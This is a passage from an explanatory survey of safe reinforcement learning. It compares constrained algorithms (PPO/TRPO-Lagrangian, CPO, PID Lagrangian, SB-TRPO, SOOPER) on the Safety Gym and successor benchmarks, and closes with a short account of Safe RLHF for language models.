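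PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty $\lambda$ for cost. The policy update tries to raise

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

and the algorithm also updates the penalty, by a rule of the form

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the agent averages 75 unsafe steps per episode, the penalty rises by 0.5. If the average drops to 15, the penalty falls by 0.1. The penalty keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, even when the cost is already falling fast, so it tends to overshoot and then oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, later modified the rule to damp these swings.

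CPO extends TRPO. At each update, it estimates how return and cost would change with the policy, then looks for the policy with the highest estimated return that lies inside the trust region and keeps estimated cost within the limit. If there is no such policy, it takes a step that only reduces cost. It doesn't carry a penalty over from one update to the next.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how badly the theoretical version of this update can go wrong:

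$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In this formula the cost is discounted, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\delta$ is the size of the trust region. The term $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With the common settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If $\epsilon_c$ is 0.1, the policy may exceed the limit by up to 140. But when each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 - 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out in this case, and CPO's record in practice matters more.

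### The baseline results

Ray and colleagues trained every algorithm in all 18 environments with three random seeds, for 270 runs in total. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so comparing seeds shows how much luck affects the result. Runs lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car, and 100 million for Doggo. The table gives the normalised scores on SG18.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
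|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly kept cost within the limit. They finished training with only 2 to 3 per cent of PPO's excess cost and about a quarter of its cost rate, but they earned only a quarter to a third of its return. CPO kept most of PPO's return but broke the limit in nearly every environment, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods.

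On SG18, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate, so neither dominates the other. On SG6, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. That dominance depends on a cost-rate difference of 0.001, which means little with three seeds.

Ray and colleagues concluded that there is a meaningful conflict between task and safety in these environments. Agents that ignored cost earned high returns by acting unsafely, so doing the task well doesn't automatically make an agent safe. But the size of the conflict is unknown. Nobody had established the highest return possible within the cost limit, so some of the lost return may be due to weak algorithms.

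The averages also conceal large differences between robots and levels, as the normalised returns show.

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 | 0.354 | 0.126 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 | 0.946 | 0.621 |

### Why CPO lost its lead

In 2017, CPO had beaten a Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust region at running in a circle without leaving a safe area and at collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. OpenAI described the 2019 results as overturning that finding. Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper, so bias against CPO probably doesn't explain the 2019 results.

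Ray and colleagues attributed the failure to approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym was harder than CPO's earlier tests. Achiam wrote more specifically in the 2021 thesis that CPO did keep its estimate of the cost within the limit, but that the estimate was apparently a poor guide to the true cost. This would also help explain why the Lagrangian methods did better. They keep raising their penalty while the agent's measured cost is too high, whereas CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update and so can repeat the same error indefinitely.

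Ray and colleagues also tested CPO without a safety margin. In most of the 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Leaving this out probably explains only part of the reversal, because CPO had nearly stayed within the limit without it in 2017, although on easier tasks.

Ray and colleagues also tuned each algorithm's settings by hand and warned that the results don't show the best any of them can do. The gap in constraint violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is too wide to be explained by the use of only three random seeds, but better tuning might narrow it. Later results were mixed. When Eckel and colleagues trained CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on a circle task with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, CPO finished with about 13 and TRPO-Lagrangian with 75. On a rebuilt version of PointGoal1,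 both exceeded the limit, CPO with 43 and TRPO-Lagrangian with 27. The 2019 experiments are good evidence that CPO can fail badly, but they don't establish that Lagrangian methods are better in general.

### Safe walking, and learning from danger

With Doggo, the Lagrangian agents nearly kept to the cost limit but achieved almost nothing, with returns of 0.0 and 0.054. CPO had a return of 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of PPO, which ignores cost.

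The agents struggled when they had to learn to walk and avoid clutter at the same time. Each was possible separately, since the unconstrained algorithms learned to walk and earned high returns, and the Lagrangian methods found useful policies within the limit in several Point environments. One plausible reason is that a clumsy walker runs into hazards, the penalty rises, and the agent learns to stay put before it has learned to steer.

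Ray and colleagues identified a more basic limitation that better tuning would not remove. All five algorithms learn from the latest batch of experience and then discard it. For Point and Car, a batch is 30 episodes, so an agent at the limit produces about 750 unsafe steps for each update. If the agent became perfectly safe, new batches would contain no examples of danger, and nothing in later updates would stop the policy from drifting back towards it. Ray and colleagues were therefore particularly interested in algorithms that store and reuse past experience, and in those that learn a model of the environment and can use it to predict accidents without causing them.

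## How the benchmark was used, criticised and rebuilt, 2020 to 2026

In the 2021 thesis, Achiam recounts that the 2019 Safety Gym experiments revealed the limits of CPO and prompted a different approach, a small change to the ordinary Lagrangian method. Achiam published the modified method with Adam Stooke and Pieter Abbeel in July 2020, eight months after Safety Gym.

### Damping the penalty

The Lagrangian agents of 2019 finished training close to the cost limit, but Lagrangian methods often exceed it during training. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost overshoot or swing up and down in most Safety Gym environments. They explained this with control theory, the engineering of holding a quantity at a target, as a thermostat does.

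In control theory terms, the usual penalty rule is integral control, because the penalty is a running total of past violations. The penalty therefore peaks just as the cost falls to the limit, when such a high penalty is no longer needed.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the rule. If $J_k$ is the average episodic cost at update $k$ and $d$ is the limit, the new penalty is

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,(J_k - d) + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_k - J_{k-1})\bigr), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + J_k - d).$$

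PID control is named after the initials of its three terms. The proportional term, weighted by $K_P$, responds to the current violation. The integral term, weighted by $K_I$, is the old running total. The derivative term, weighted by $K_D$, responds to a rising cost.

To illustrate with invented settings, let the limit be 25, $K_I$ 0.01 and $K_P$ 0.02, and suppose the cost falls over four updates.

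| Average cost | Penalty, integral term only | Penalty with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 55 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 35 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With only the integral term, the penalty is highest at the end, but adding the proportional term makes it start high and fall as the agent improves. The derivative term can raise the penalty before any violation. For example, if the cost rises from 10 to 20 and $K_D$ is 0.05, the term adds 0.5 to the penalty even though the agent is still under the limit.

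Stooke and colleagues also showed mathematically why the proportional term helps. Write $x$ for the policy's parameters and $g(x)$ for the excess cost. In a simplified, continuous version of the problem, the old rule gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0,$$

which has the form of the equation for a weight on a spring, with $A$ as the friction. The proportional term replaces $A$ with $A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$, where $\beta$ is the term's strength. The extra part can add friction but never remove it.

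They tested the method in PointGoal1, CarButton1, DoggoGoal2 and DoggoButton1, with four runs per setting. Their main measure of harm was the amount by which the average cost exceeded the limit, summed over all policy updates. The proportional term reduced this sum in all four environments across a wide range of $K_I$. A large $K_I$ could also remove the swings without the proportional term, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the return fell. In 2019, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, had rejected counting only excess cost because it ignores all cost below the limit.

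The cost limits were also looser than in 2019. They were 25 in PointGoal1, 50 in CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and up to 200 in DoggoButton1, which lets the robot spend a fifth of every episode in unsafe contact. In 2019, Lagrangian agents with the Doggo robot had achieved almost nothing at a limit of 25, and the PID experiments don't show that better control of the penalty would have changed that.

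Later comparisons were less favourable to PID control. In *Saute RL* (2022), it performed about as well as TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task with the Car robot, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian, but one episode in a hundred had a cost above 83 with PID control and above 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. PID control steadies the average cost from one update to the next, but it does not prevent a policy from being safe in most episodes and very unsafe in a few.

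### New software with the old limit

OpenAI archived the Safety Gym code, which relied on mujoco-py, a library that connects Python to the MuJoCo simulator. The library received no updates after 2021 and required particular compiler versions to install, so new users had trouble getting the benchmark to run.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark at Peking University as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which uses MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. They kept the three robots, the Goal, Button and Push tasks, and the original kinds of unsafe object. They also adjusted the physics of the Point and Car robots, which had tended to oscillate too much, so scores on the rebuilt tasks are not strictly comparable with those from 2019.

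The rebuilt benchmark is also much larger, with new robots, more realistic camera images, and tasks in which several agents control different parts of one body. The new Velocity tasks have no obstacles. Instead, the robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost for running too fast. Ji and colleagues also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that gave later researchers a common set of baselines.

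The cost limit of 25 stayed in use through all these changes, although Ray and colleagues had chosen it only for their own experiments. In October 2026, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) still used it on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with costs of 0 or 1 per step. A month later, *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) used it as the default on eight tasks.

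Liu and colleagues also tried limits of 15 and 5, and their results show that the effect of tightening the limit depends on the task. One of their baselines was TD3-Lagrangian, which stores and reuses past experience. On PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 5 cut its average cost from 24.1 to 4.1, while its return fell only from 23.5 to 22.7. The agent could therefore avoid five sixths of the unsafe steps with little loss of return. On a Velocity task with a four-legged robot, the same change halved the return, from 2,540 to 1,267, although the results at the tighter limit varied widely. With a better algorithm, the conflict between task and safety that Ray and colleagues reported seems to be small in at least one of their environments.

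These results also support Ray and colleagues' interest in algorithms that reuse experience. After the same 3 million steps on PointGoal1, CPO's return was only 7.1. Liu and colleagues noted that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so the comparison measures how fast the algorithms learn more than how well they can eventually perform.

The same limit can also mean different things in different papers. Ray and colleagues limited the undiscounted sum of costs, but Ji and colleagues defined the constraint on the discounted sum. If a robot is unsafe in 2.5 per cent of steps, spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, its undiscounted cost is 25 and its discounted cost, with a discount factor of 0.99, is about 2.5. An algorithm that compared the discounted sum with a limit of 25 would therefore allow about ten times as many unsafe steps.

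Work on oscillation continued after PID control was introduced. Liu and colleagues still describe repeated crossing of the cost limit as a central problem of Lagrangian methods. During training, their algorithm searches for a safer action close to the policy's own and moves the policy towards it. The weight on this correction does not shrink when the agent becomes safe. On PointGoal1, the two versions of their algorithm had slightly lower returns than the corresponding PID versions, but their average costs were 12.6 and 9.6, compared with 26.5 and 23.1.

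### A limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, rejected cost limits above zero for safety-critical work. They accepted such limits for things like battery use or wear, where some cost is normal. But if a cost stands for a robot hitting a person, they argued, no number of collisions per episode is acceptable, and a limit of 25 is just a setting that researchers adjust to make training work. They set the limit to zero and measured the share of episodes without an unsafe step.

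Existing algorithms work badly under this limit. A Lagrangian penalty can only rise, because the cost is never below zero. CPO ignores reward whenever it can't meet the limit within one update, and Wagner and colleagues give a small example of how this can stop it from ever learning the best policy. An agent can enter a second state, where one action is unsafe and the other is safe and earns a reward. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. CPO starts with a policy that sometimes takes the unsafe action, so it never makes entering more likely, and it can end up avoiding the second state instead of learning to take the safe action there.

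Each SB-TRPO update has to achieve only a fixed share, normally 75 per cent, of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. Wagner and colleagues proved that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest return possible at that cost. The proof doesn't cover the practical algorithm, because that works with estimates.

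They trained each method for 20 million steps with five seeds. These are their results on PointGoal2, where every method had a cost limit of zero.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes with no unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | -1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

On the other level 2 versions of Goal and Push, SB-TRPO completed 66 to 79 per cent of episodes without an unsafe step. It reached 99 per cent on the easier Circle task with Car. It is a better compromise than the baselines, though CPO's agents were safer but useless. Its returns are also low. At the original reward scale, a return of 2.4 corresponds to roughly one completed goal in 1,000 steps. Methods with returns of 6 or 7 on PointGoal2 averaged about 90 to 110 unsafe steps per episode.

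The table is also strong evidence against judging safety by an average. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would easily pass the 2019 test, but if 68 per cent of episodes have no cost, the other 32 per cent must average about 56 unsafe steps each. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, and recommend extra safeguards when deploying such an agent. The environments may also contribute, because Safety Gym never checked that a robot could complete its task in every layout without incurring a cost.

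### Faster simulation and more seeds

Most of these comparisons rest on a few runs, because simulation is slow. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that runs both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor, with thousands of copies of an environment in parallel. On three tasks shared by both benchmarks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and CRAX at 340,000 to about a million. CRAX's peak was 25 to 180 times as high, but Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies. All the CRAX experiments together took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimated that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed almost a year.

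They used the speed to find out how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. They trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the final scores. On average, the interval extended above and below the mean by about 90 per cent of its value with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Adding more seeds after that narrowed it much less. Three seeds could also give false confidence, because on two tasks the first three runs happened to agree and the interval was narrower than with all 20.

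Ray and colleagues used three seeds in 2019. If their environments were about as variable, a score from a single environment was uncertain by about 40 per cent. Averaging over 18 environments would reduce this to about 10 per cent, provided the errors were independent. The finding that CPO violated constraints more than the Lagrangian methods is reliable, because its average violation was more than 20 times that of either one, but small differences in single environments are not reliable. Wagner and colleagues used five seeds, as did Liu and colleagues, and Simsir and colleagues used six.

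CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods for 500 million steps per run, again with a limit of 25. FOCOPS is a simpler relative of CPO, and P3O keeps raising its penalty as long as the agent exceeds the limit. The table's last column counts the tasks on which each method had the highest return among methods that met the limit.

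| Method | Tasks within the limit, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe return, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO with PID control | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the only method that met every limit at levels 2 and 3, but it never had the highest return at those levels. Similarly, in 2019 it nearly met the limit and got about a quarter of the unconstrained return. The tasks are quite different, though. Only some are adapted from Safety-Gymnasium, and those have denser hazards and, in the harder versions of Push, a moving goal. In others, a humanoid has to crouch under a low ceiling, or a six-legged robot has to keep some feet off the ground. The comparison also leaves out CPO, so it doesn't retest the most surprising finding of 2019.

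The low returns may be partly due to tuning. In one Push task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a PPO setting unrelated to safety, which limits how much each update can gain by changing the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The returns of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID control and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS. Ray and colleagues had warned that hand-tuning limited what they could conclude from their own results, and a change this large suggests that the warning applies to most rankings of these methods.

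CRAX also includes a version of the first transfer experiment that Ray and colleagues suggested, in which the task stays the same and the safety requirements change. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without constraints and then continued training them with a constrained method. This helped a two-legged walker but not the Point robot in Goal. With a robot arm, every method except FOCOPS went over the limit after the switch.

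### Harm during training

Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to count the harm an agent does while it learns, but most later work concentrates on the trained agent. Liu and colleagues base their final tables on 500 test episodes after training. Simsir and colleagues summarise each run by its last ten recorded points, although they also plot cost throughout training. Wagner and colleagues state that safe exploration is outside their scope because they assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes the problem that Safety Gym was built to study.

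The main CRAX results also describe final policies, but an appendix reports how far each method exceeded the limit on average during training. P3O, which most often had the best safe return, also had the largest excess on every level 1 task where any method broke the limit, except Circle. On the task that restricts a humanoid's running speed, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. Three of the four methods compared broke the limit during training on that task, although all four met it at the end. PID control exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either broke it, which supports the original case for PID control.

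*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses the original problem directly by requiring the expected cost to stay within the limit for every policy the agent uses during training. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe but performs poorly, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. SOOPER also learns a model of the environment and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are.

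Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over. With a limit of 25, a cost so far of 10 and an estimate of 12, the total is 22, so the agent may go ahead. If the cost so far were 14, the total would be 26 and the cautious policy would take control. Amodei and colleagues described the same principle in 2016, when they suggested allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover.

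The agent does its riskier exploration inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can do better safely. As the model improves, the estimates become less pessimistic and the agent can try more. Wendl and colleagues proved that this method keeps every policy used in training within the limit with high probability, provided that the starting policy is safe and the model's uncertainty estimates are sound.

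The results for SOOPER include the largest cost recorded at any time during training, which reveals a single bad period that the 2019 cost rate could average away. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks in the main comparison, some of them from Safety Gym. It was also used to train a small remote-controlled racing car on a real track with obstacles. Across five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy and met the safety constraint throughout.

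This is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn safely outside a simulator, but the method depends heavily on its starting policy. In one test on PointGoal1, that policy came from 2 million recorded steps, and the reported training costs exclude any harm done while collecting them. The method cannot start without a safe policy or a simulator good enough to produce one.

### Costs learned from people

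Ray and colleagues had answered the objection about faulty specifications by pointing out that an agent could learn its cost function from people. Researchers have since applied this idea to language models. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains a reward model on human judgements of how helpful a language model's answers are, and a cost model on separate judgements of how harmful they are. It then uses a Lagrangian method to make the answers more helpful while keeping the expected harm within a limit.

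This is the same constrained problem as in Safety Gym, except that the reward and cost functions both come from human judgements. Because the two are separate, the people who compare answers don't have to decide how much helpfulness would make up for a given harm. The cost model can still miss harms that people overlooked.
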